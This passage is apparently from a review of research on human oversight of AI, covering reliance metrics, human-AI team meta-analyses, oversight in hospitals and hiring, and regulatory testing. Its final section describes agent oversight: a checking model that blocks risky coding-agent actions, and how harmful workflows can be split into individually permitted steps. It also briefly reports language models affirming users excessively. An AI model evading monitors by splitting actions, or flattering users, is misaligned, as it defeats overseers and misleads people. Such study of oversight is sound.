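A sudden change in the override rate can still be a useful warning. If a hospital's radiologists go from overriding 12 percent of an AI tool's outputs to 2 percent in a month, someone should find out whether the tool improved or the radiologists stopped checking.

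### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To separate good switches from bad ones, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps their own right answer ÷ cases where only the person was right at first

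In the example, relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. A person who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a person who always ignored it would score the reverse. Someone who scored 1 on both would get 90 of the 100 scans right and the other ten wrong, because both answers to those ten were wrong.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. When a radiologist and a tool both report a bleed, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the radiologist relied on the tool. A simpler measure, how often people end up with the AI's right answers, includes these cases and so may count mere agreement as good judgement. To tell reliance from agreement, researchers have to record the person's answer before showing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for doing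 this: if the final answer is wrong, it matters whether the AI's advice led the person to abandon the right answer or the person would have got it wrong anyway.

They keep the term "appropriate reliance" for a level of performance that suits the purpose. In their own study, they set that level at complementarity, which means the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The radiologist in the example just misses it, because the pair only matches the tool. The radiologist rejected the tool's answer in six cases where only the tool was right, which offset the six cases where the radiologist was right to overrule it. One more good decision of either kind would have put the pair ahead.

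Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. Half of them also saw an explanation that highlighted the words behind the AI's answer.

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
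| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations increased relative AI reliance (at the edge of statistical significance) without significantly reducing self-reliance. Neither group did significantly better than people alone, so neither reached complementarity.

Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 percent of the cases where only the AI was right, and in 28.1 percent of the cases where only they were right. These similar rates suggest that people were reluctant to switch whether or not the AI was right. That counts against Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The reluctance was reasonable, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of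 them, no better than chance in a two-way choice.

A single combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several types of data, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, people correctly overrode it in only 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

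Recording people's answers before they see the AI's recommendation is simple in an experiment but awkward in a hospital, where radiologists normally see the CT tool's markings as soon as they open a scan. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour being measured, because people who commit to an answer first rely less on wrong recommendations. A hospital could ask for first answers on a sample of scans, but it couldn't assume that the results apply to the rest.

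### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

The two ratios show what kinds of mistakes people make, but not how well anyone could have done with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard for that. It also tries to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. But studies of individual decisions often found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests they followed it too much.

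Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's performance with that of an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. This takes four quantities:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker, who sees each case and picks the answer more likely to be right.
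- The constrained benchmark is the best score the rational decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the real person.
- The observed score is what the real person achieved.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the observed score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI judgment could add.

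For the 100 scans, suppose that a perfect reader could always tell from the scan which answer was right. The baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 90. The rational decision-maker would follow the tool in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the radiologist followed it in 18, which is slightly too few. With 18 switches the best possible score is 88. Therefore:

reliance loss = (90 − 88) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.2

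discrimination loss = (88 − 80) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.8

Urging the radiologist to trust the tool more would recover at most two of the ten lost scans. Recovering the other eight depends on knowing when to trust it. The radiologist can already judge this to some extent, because they got 80 answers right, while switching at random in 18 of the 30 disagreements would have given about 76.

The radiologist rejected the tool six times when it was right, which looks like under-reliance, and accepted it four times when it was wrong, which looks like over-reliance. These errors don't contradict each other, because both come mostly from the same failure to tell when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

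Some scans are too blurred for anyone to know who is right, so assuming a perfect reader sets the benchmark too high. The true benchmark would be below 90, and the radiologist would have less room to improve. When every case is unique, Guo and colleagues can only estimate upper and lower limits for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they assume that the right answer can be determined from each case, as in the calculation above. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group.

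They reanalysed three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants, so the experiment had little chance of showing complementarity. People made better decisions when told how accurate the AI was than when shown a heatmap, mainly because the accuracy information reduced the discrimination loss.

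The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the US law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was optimal, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

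In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, so the form of the answer can affect how good an overseer appears to be.

This framework is probably the best available tool for diagnosing why a human-AI pair underperforms, but it needs a lot of data. Researchers must have the person's first answer, the right answer and a value for each outcome. Assigning these values is also useful, because researchers must then decide whether a missed bleed should count for more than a false alarm.

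### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Their search of three databases returned 5,126 papers, and they kept the 74 that met their criteria, chiefly that a paper reported how people alone, AI alone and the combination had performed. Those papers gave 370 measured effects.

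The effects are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results on accuracy, error and quality can be averaged together. A negative value means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
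| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 effects and could be zero. The evidence is much stronger for a difference between cases where people alone outperformed the AI and cases where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

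In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply to a radiologist who signs a report with the tool's help, but hardly to a safety officer who watches for drift or to a system that defers some cases. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Effects also varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular hospital.

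The AI in those experiments was mostly older, non-generative software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later covered generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and this set had almost no overlap with the first. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

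The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI by itself. Removing eight outlying experiments changes it to −0.20, so it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown, though it is evidence against the hope that more capable models would remove it. The update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of its models are probably weaker than those in use now. If models keep improving relative to people, there will be more tasks of the kind where adding a person has lowered performance.

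Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the idea behind deferral, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as something to test in future experiments. They ran many such analyses without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check.

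A different explanation for the poor results is that participants had no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback.

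When people had both explanations and feedback, the average effect compared with the better of the human or the AI alone was +0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to +0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31, and the interval (−0.48 to −0.11) excludes zero. This may explain why explanations made no difference on average in 2024, since people can learn from an explanation which of the AI's answers to distrust only if they find out which ones were wrong. But none of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may be due to something else about them.

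The finding suggests that a hospital using the CT tool could make a fairly cheap improvement by sending radiologists the results of patients' later scans and operations, particularly where the radiologists had disagreed with the tool. Radiologists often don't hear what happened to a patient after they signed the report.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI performs better than the person, people can beat their own unaided performance simply by always following it. Improvement over the person alone is then weak evidence that the person contributes anything, and it is unclear why a person should be involved at all unless there are legal or ethical reasons. In oversight there usually are such reasons, so an overseer who fails to beat the AI can still serve a purpose, but an organisation can't justify the overseer by average accuracy.

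### What health care studies measure

Medicine has a large share of the studies that could settle these questions, but they measure different things. A 2026 scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, selected 140 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 from 17,463 records. Most of the evidence came from studies of diagnosis, which mainly measured task performance. Studies of administration and documentation measured time savings, acceptability and fit with existing work. The review concludes that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually relied on short-term results instead of outcomes for patients or health systems. Few papers tested accountability or patient safety, though many discussed them.

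Most of the studies reported that people and AI did better together, usually compared with clinicians working alone. Only some studies also tested the AI alone. The meta-analyses also found gains over people working alone, so the studies' results are not clearly more encouraging. Both meta-analyses found signs that small studies with large gains of this kind may be over-represented in the published literature.

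Measures are inconsistent even within one specialty. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) includes two radiology studies among its examples. One measured sensitivity, specificity and outcomes, and the other gathered radiologists' opinions of a tool in early use. Both are reasonable things to study, but a tool could do well in one and badly in the other, and averaging the two results would be meaningless.

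Fragiadakis and colleagues propose choosing measures according to whether the person leads, the AI leads or the two share the decision. This would make studies of similar arrangements easier to compare, but it would not by itself lead researchers to measure patient outcomes instead of task performance.

### Can anyone test for compliance?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, so somebody will have to judge whether a given arrangement meets that requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches to judging this.

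The first way to measure oversight is a checklist. An auditor confirms, for example, that someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI output too much, that the overseer is adequately trained, and that there is a stop button. Checklists are inexpensive and familiar from other product rules. But a hospital could tick all three boxes for a radiologist who signs every draft without reading it. Adding items doesn't solve this, because the list has no natural end. It could also specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and someone would still have to decide how often to repeat the check.

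The second approach is to test the oversight itself. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while testers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Testers can also compare several designs to see which works best. This produces direct evidence, but it requires specialists in experiments with people, and the results may not apply at another hospital or after the next software update.

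Another obstacle is the number of errors a test needs. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 wrong outputs, the hit rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent, which covers both a mediocre overseer and a very good one. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. If the tool is wrong on 2 percent of scans, the first test needs about 1,000 scans and the second about 10,000. Planting known errors would shorten the test considerably, but it would also make errors more common than they are in real work.

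Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against, and it is hard to say what would prove that an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that if such terms are left vague, small businesses may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, and other organisations may defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one.

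They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That condition seems too weak, because the radiologist who signs everything unread would produce a clear but wrong checklist result. It would be safer to choose where to test by how much harm a failure could do, and to use checklists for things an auditor can see, such as whether the stop button works.

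### From accuracy to harm prevented

Even a good empirical test mostly measures accuracy, whereas Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by the reduced likelihood and severity of harm. These two measures can give very different results. In the 100-scan example, the tool alone and the radiologist working with it are both right on 80 scans, so the radiologist doesn't improve accuracy. The table assumes that a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. It counts the harm only in the 30 scans where the radiologist and tool first disagreed, because the results for the other 70 are the same with or without the radiologist.

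| Who makes which errors at first | Harm with the tool alone | Harm with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses bleeds; the radiologist raises false alarms | 10 missed bleeds = 100 | 4 missed bleeds + 6 false alarms = 46 |
| The tool raises false alarms; the radiologist misses bleeds | 10 false alarms = 10 | 4 false alarms + 6 missed bleeds = 64 |

In the first case the radiologist prevents more than half of the harm, and in the second the radiologist makes it six times worse. Accuracy, the override rate and both reliance ratios are identical in both. Discussing radiology and bail decisions, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a person may be worth including even where the AI is more accurate on average, if the person reduces the number of rare but very serious errors. They recommend measures that weight errors by their seriousness.

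Weighting errors still leaves out what happens after the report. A corrected report prevents harm only if it arrives in time to change the treatment. Some of the errors caught would have done no harm anyway, because the emergency doctor had already acted on the patient's symptoms. Counts of correct reports also leave out the delays that the CT tool can cause when it reorders the waiting list.

To find out how much harm oversight prevents, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, but few hospitals would let the tool report alone. Researchers could instead compare two ways of overseeing it, such as showing radiologists the markings at once or only after they form a first impression, and then follow patients for late treatment, unnecessary procedures and deaths. Such a study would have to be very large because serious harm is rare. Even the Swedish mammography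 trial, with more than 100,000 women, could not establish whether AI support reduced interval cancers.

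## Oversight as work inside organisations

In most experiments on reliance, one person works through a fixed set of cases with one AI system. A radiologist who oversees the CT tool also has to finish a shift, report to a clinical lead and talk to emergency doctors on the phone. Social researchers therefore study oversight as a job that people do among colleagues, usually alongside other duties.

Gaube and colleagues include these conditions in their account of how people intervene. Overseers must be capable of acting, which takes permission, skill, willingness and coordination with any other overseers. The action must also be feasible at that moment, given the effort it takes, the consequences of a delay and the organisation's rules. A radiologist may be allowed to rewrite an AI tool's draft report but still leave a doubtful sentence in it because thirty more scans are waiting.

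### How a problem moves up through a hospital

Gaube and colleagues' CT case has three levels of oversight: real-time, systemic and compliance. The people at each level get different information at different intervals, and different things can keep a problem from reaching them.

| Level | What reaches the overseers | When they look | What can hide a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Flags, confidence scores and highlighted regions, beside the scan and the patient's history | Continuously during the shift | Interruptions, misleading highlights, doubt about when to intervene |
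| Systemic | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, IT tickets, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | Incomplete logs, averages that mask serious errors, gradual acceptance of faults as normal |
| Compliance | Audit findings, notices of harm, patients' claims, reports from the other two levels | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Late reports, untraceable records, criteria with too little clinical detail |

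Suppose the tool begins to flag calcium deposits as bleeds after a software update. The radiologist can ignore the flag, look at the region again, ask for a second opinion or stop displaying the tool's output. None of these responses changes the tool, so the next radiologist gets the same false flags. Someone has to tell the safety team before the tool can be changed.

In this case, radiologists record clinically significant discrepancies where the rules require it. But a false flag that takes ten seconds to dismiss may not seem significant enough to report. The safety team might then learn of the problem only from logs of the tool's outputs and the radiologists' responses, if the hospital keeps them. With good logs, the team would see a jump in overrides after the update at the next review.

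Senior radiologists and the safety team can restrict or suspend the tool, or keep it and change how radiologists work, for example by training them to recognise the error or changing the order in which they read scans. Retraining the model may depend on the vendor. Gaube and colleagues list this dependence as a constraint at this level, along with limited resources and poor IT.

Regulators can withdraw the tool's certification, but they and the compliance officers judge it against its approved use and certified performance, regardless of what local doctors prefer. If the tool's false flags stay within the certified error rate, neither group may have grounds to act, however much time the radiologists lose.

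The people with the most power over the tool are therefore the furthest from individual patients, and they depend on reports from radiologists who have little time to write them. Outsourcing adds to the distance. If a hospital sends its night-time scans to an outside company that uses a different AI tool, the radiologists who see that tool's errors work for a different organisation from the hospital's safety team.

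### When several people share the job

Adding overseers can weaken oversight if each relies on the others. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English and can lower their ratings.

The hiring manager checks individual applicants with a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors, and can ignore the AI's rating. A technician watches the system's benchmarks, including measures of fairness between groups, and can stop the system. Compliance officers decide whether reported problems amount to unfairness, and can also stop the system.

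Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers in this case. They don't say which two, but it could happen between the manager and the technician. For example, an applicant with a strong accent might get a rating of 48 percent from a crackling recording. The manager may assume that the technician would have noticed any problem with accents, while the technician, whose benchmarks all look normal, may assume that the manager listens to poor recordings. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if both people make them, nobody listens to the recording.

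The instructions make this more likely because they let each overseer decide when to intervene. The manager also has many applicants to assess and a group leader who expects them to finish quickly. A firmer rule could require the manager to assess an applicant without the AI whenever transcription errors exceed a set rate, and to report the case to the technician. The employer would have to allow time for this.

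The air traffic control case carries a similar risk, because the division of responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors can be unclear. But the supervisors also manage the controllers' workload by monitoring traffic in each sector of airspace and splitting busy sectors or merging quiet ones. A radiology department could similarly reassign scans when one radiologist has too many to check properly.

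### What the work is like

Overseers often don't have time to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which four groups of three people from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each.

Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two are sensible ways to use limited time. Choosing easy tests may be less effective, however pleasant, because it would leave the hard answers unchecked, and an AI grader may well make more mistakes on those.

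Afterwards, participants said they needed a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and the AI. The researchers combined these answers with SMART, a model from work psychology. In this model, good work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

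Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, used the same model to study overseers in a real job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. They had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, in addition to teaching and marking. The researchers observed twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

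The tutors mostly found the workload tolerable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They complained that the work was repetitive, that it gave them little contact with students or each other, and that they couldn't see whether their feedback made any difference. For the last weeks, the researchers added two features to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a way to share conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community.

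The tutors still doubted, with some reason, that their feedback mattered. The researchers used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between what overseers do and how the system behaves. A radiologist who reports the CT tool's false flags and never hears back is in much the same position.

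Eight tutors on one course are a small sample, and the risks were low compared with those in a hospital. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work, so the findings don't establish whether they would have caught more errors if they had liked it better. Faas and colleagues regard poor work design as itself a way for oversight to fail. That seems plausible, since bored people tend to become less vigilant, but testing it would require a study that measures both satisfaction and error detection.

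### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Overseers in both studies wanted more contact with their peers. Banks (2026) suggests in *Humans-around-the-loop* that such contact also affects how well they oversee. The essay builds on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law depends on networks of social interaction. If they are right, a hospital can't get good oversight just by giving a skilled radiologist an AI tool and the authority to override it. Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people affected by their decisions.

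AI can weaken relationships among professionals because its output looks certain. A radiologist who would once have asked a colleague about a doubtful shadow may accept the tool's 95 percent score instead, and both miss a conversation they might have learned from. Banks also worries that AI systems will make professionals less tolerant of criticism, citing a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did. That concern applies to professionals who discuss their cases with a chatbot, but much less to those who use a tool that marks bleeds on scans.

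On this view, developers need to study how professionals work together as well as consult individual experts. Professionals can help choose data, monitor models and fit a tool to the standards of their field. For the CT tool, a radiologist in regular contact with the vendor's engineers could tell them about the calcium deposits without waiting for the monthly review.

The people affected by AI decisions may have the weakest connection to the overseers. In Gaube and colleagues' CT case, patients' complaints and negligence claims reach the compliance level, often long after the scan.

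Banks presents an argument but no experiment. Researchers could test part of it by comparing how many of the tool's errors radiologists catch in departments where they regularly discuss those errors as a group and in departments where they don't.

### Discretion, incentives and the overseer's own biases

Authority to override an AI helps only if people use it well. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

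The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. They also received money and chose how much to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

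One group of professionals decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they were using, and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

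The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI, while with the generic AI they favoured men over women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants often rejected the AI's advice, so blind obedience can't explain these results. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants' own preferences also biased their choices, about equally in all three groups. The generic AI added further bias, even though participants knew that it discriminated.

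Money may have influenced participants' decisions, since most would have earned more by always following either AI than they did from their own choices. Overriding the generic AI for fairness could therefore have cost them money. Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and group discussions. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether the final decisions had been right.

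The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for overseers whose pay depends on applicants' performance. It doesn't test what they would do if an employer checked their overrides for bias or penalised discriminatory choices. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring overrides and AI-assisted decisions, which would subject the overseers' own judgement to systemic oversight.

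Research on child-welfare staff gives a more favourable picture of discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a risk score when they decide whether a report of possible child abuse needs investigation. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

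The difference between the two studies may come partly from the information people had. Hotline workers could draw on the call itself, while the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had only the same few facts about each applicant that the AI had. Discretion is probably most useful when overseers know something relevant that the system doesn't. The errors also differ, since a wrong score may conflict with the facts of a case in a way that a discriminatory recommendation does not. The hotline finding doesn't establish that the children were safer, because a worker who rejects a wrong score can still make the wrong decision about the child.

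### Green's case for institutional oversight

Governments often rely on discretion of this kind when they adopt algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and sorted them by what they ask of people:

- Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means.
- Others stress that people must keep discretion over the final decision.
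- A third group requires human input to be "meaningful".

Under the first approach, an agency can escape the restriction by having an employee approve each output. The second depends on people using their discretion to correct the algorithm's mistakes, but they may instead override good advice or add their own biases. The third rules out token approval, but somebody still has to define "meaningful" oversight and give people the means to carry it out.

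Green objects that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that all of these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and the agency and its vendor can avoid accountability when the algorithm does harm. The second problem makes the first worse, because an agency that relies on a safeguard that doesn't work may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

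Research by Aoki (2021) suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. If the oversight is ineffective, that trust is misplaced.

Green proposes making institutions, instead of individual overseers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

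Under Green's proposal, a county that wanted a risk score for child-welfare decisions would have to explain why a statistical prediction should influence those decisions, and test whether its own staff could recognise wrong scores under their normal caseload. This puts the burden of proof on the county before it adopts the tool, when rejecting it is still easy. Under the policies Green criticises, the county could buy the tool and tell staff to use their judgement.

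In Green's institutional oversight, a review determines whether an agency should use a tool, while at the systemic level of Gaube and colleagues' framework, safety teams monitor a tool that a hospital already uses. An organisation could need both, because a tool that passes the review may deteriorate later.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms doesn't hold in every setting. The hotline workers responded to wrong scores, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually did better than people working alone. But Green's first stage depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it. The hiring and lending experiment and the research on automation bias give good reasons to accept that claim.

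In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, as if the strengths of both would simply combine. *Humans in the Loop* also points out that the law already affects whether people stay involved in decisions, often in problematic ways.

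Another proposal, from research on the draft EU AI Act, shares Green's focus on institutions but keeps the individual overseer. It would design oversight jobs on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Overseers would serve for limited periods, decide some matters collectively and have to justify their decisions, which others could challenge. For the hiring tool, this could mean that two managers independently assess a sample of applicants and that rejected applicants can ask for a review. These measures would make one person's bias or inattention easier to notice, but they need more staff, and collective decisions could bring back the diffusion of responsibility that Gaube and colleagues found.

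Green's proposal also has practical difficulties. A convincing test of oversight needs many known errors, which a small agency may not be able to collect before it adopts a system. Democratic approval could lend legitimacy to a bad tool if the public sees weak evidence or few people take part. The proposal is also designed for governments. A private employer that buys a hiring tool has no electorate to consult, so a regulator or the workforce would have to approve the tool instead.

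### Humanwashing

Companies can also use the promise of oversight to sell AI systems. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this with greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" now makes people feel safe without specifying what the human does.

Part of their argument concerns the word "loop". In the remote control systems that Sheridan studied, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. This forms a loop that a person can be part of. Most AI decision systems have no such loop. A bank's system, for example, takes information about an applicant from several sources and produces a decision, which doesn't normally return to those sources.

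The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the difference between having information and having control. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" hears what is happening but doesn't usually have to act, whereas an operator in a control loop sends instructions that change what the machine does. A company could therefore say it has a human in the loop when an employee merely receives notifications.

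Wilson and colleagues find a real loop in interactive machine learning, but its purpose is to train the model using people's feedback, not to oversee the model's decisions. The tutors' feedback on the learning assistant came close to such a loop, but the researchers used it only once.

The law can also encourage humanwashing. Some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may benefit from saying that a person was involved, while the people affected learn little about what that person did.

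Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the human is training the system or taking part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, they recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence supports it. Where the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human involvement probably humanwashing.

The last test could be unfair to a careful radiologist who rarely has reason to change an excellent tool's reports. Planting errors in the reports could distinguish that radiologist from one who approves everything unread.

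Wilson and colleagues' paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. They plan to survey people who are supposed to check or override AI systems about how often they do so, and to observe some of them at work. Meanwhile, a hospital that advertises radiologist review of its CT tool could publish how many planted errors the radiologists catch and how much time they have for each scan.

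## Overseeing AI agents that act in many steps

A radiologist who oversees the CT tool judges one output at a time. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent may have to oversee hundreds of actions, and is usually also the user who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person has to pursue their own goal while permitting individual actions, checking that each is correct and safe, and foreseeing its consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them.

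A long sequence of actions is also harder to judge one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on how agents ask for approval, observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might copy patient records into a project folder and later publish the folder, and each step could look reasonable to someone who had forgotten the other.

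### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a hospital's software developer asks a coding agent to make the radiologists' waiting list show how long each scan has been waiting. The table follows this task under the rules of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it changes a file or runs a command, and an auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead.

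| Stage | What happens | Where the developer can look or intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The developer writes standing instructions for the agent | Choose which folders, commands and services it may use |
| Instruction | The developer describes the change | State requirements the agent might not infer |
| Plan | The agent proposes what to change and how | Reject or edit the plan before any code exists |
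| Reading | The agent searches the project's files | Watch; neither mode asks for approval |
| Editing | The agent changes files in the project | Manual: approve each change. Auto: compare the versions afterwards |
| Running commands | The agent runs tests or contacts other systems | Manual: approve each command. Auto: step in after the checking model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total |
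| Finished change | The agent reports what it did | Read the code, test it, send it back |
| Release | The change goes into the hospital's live software | Ask a colleague to review it, refuse it, or undo it later |

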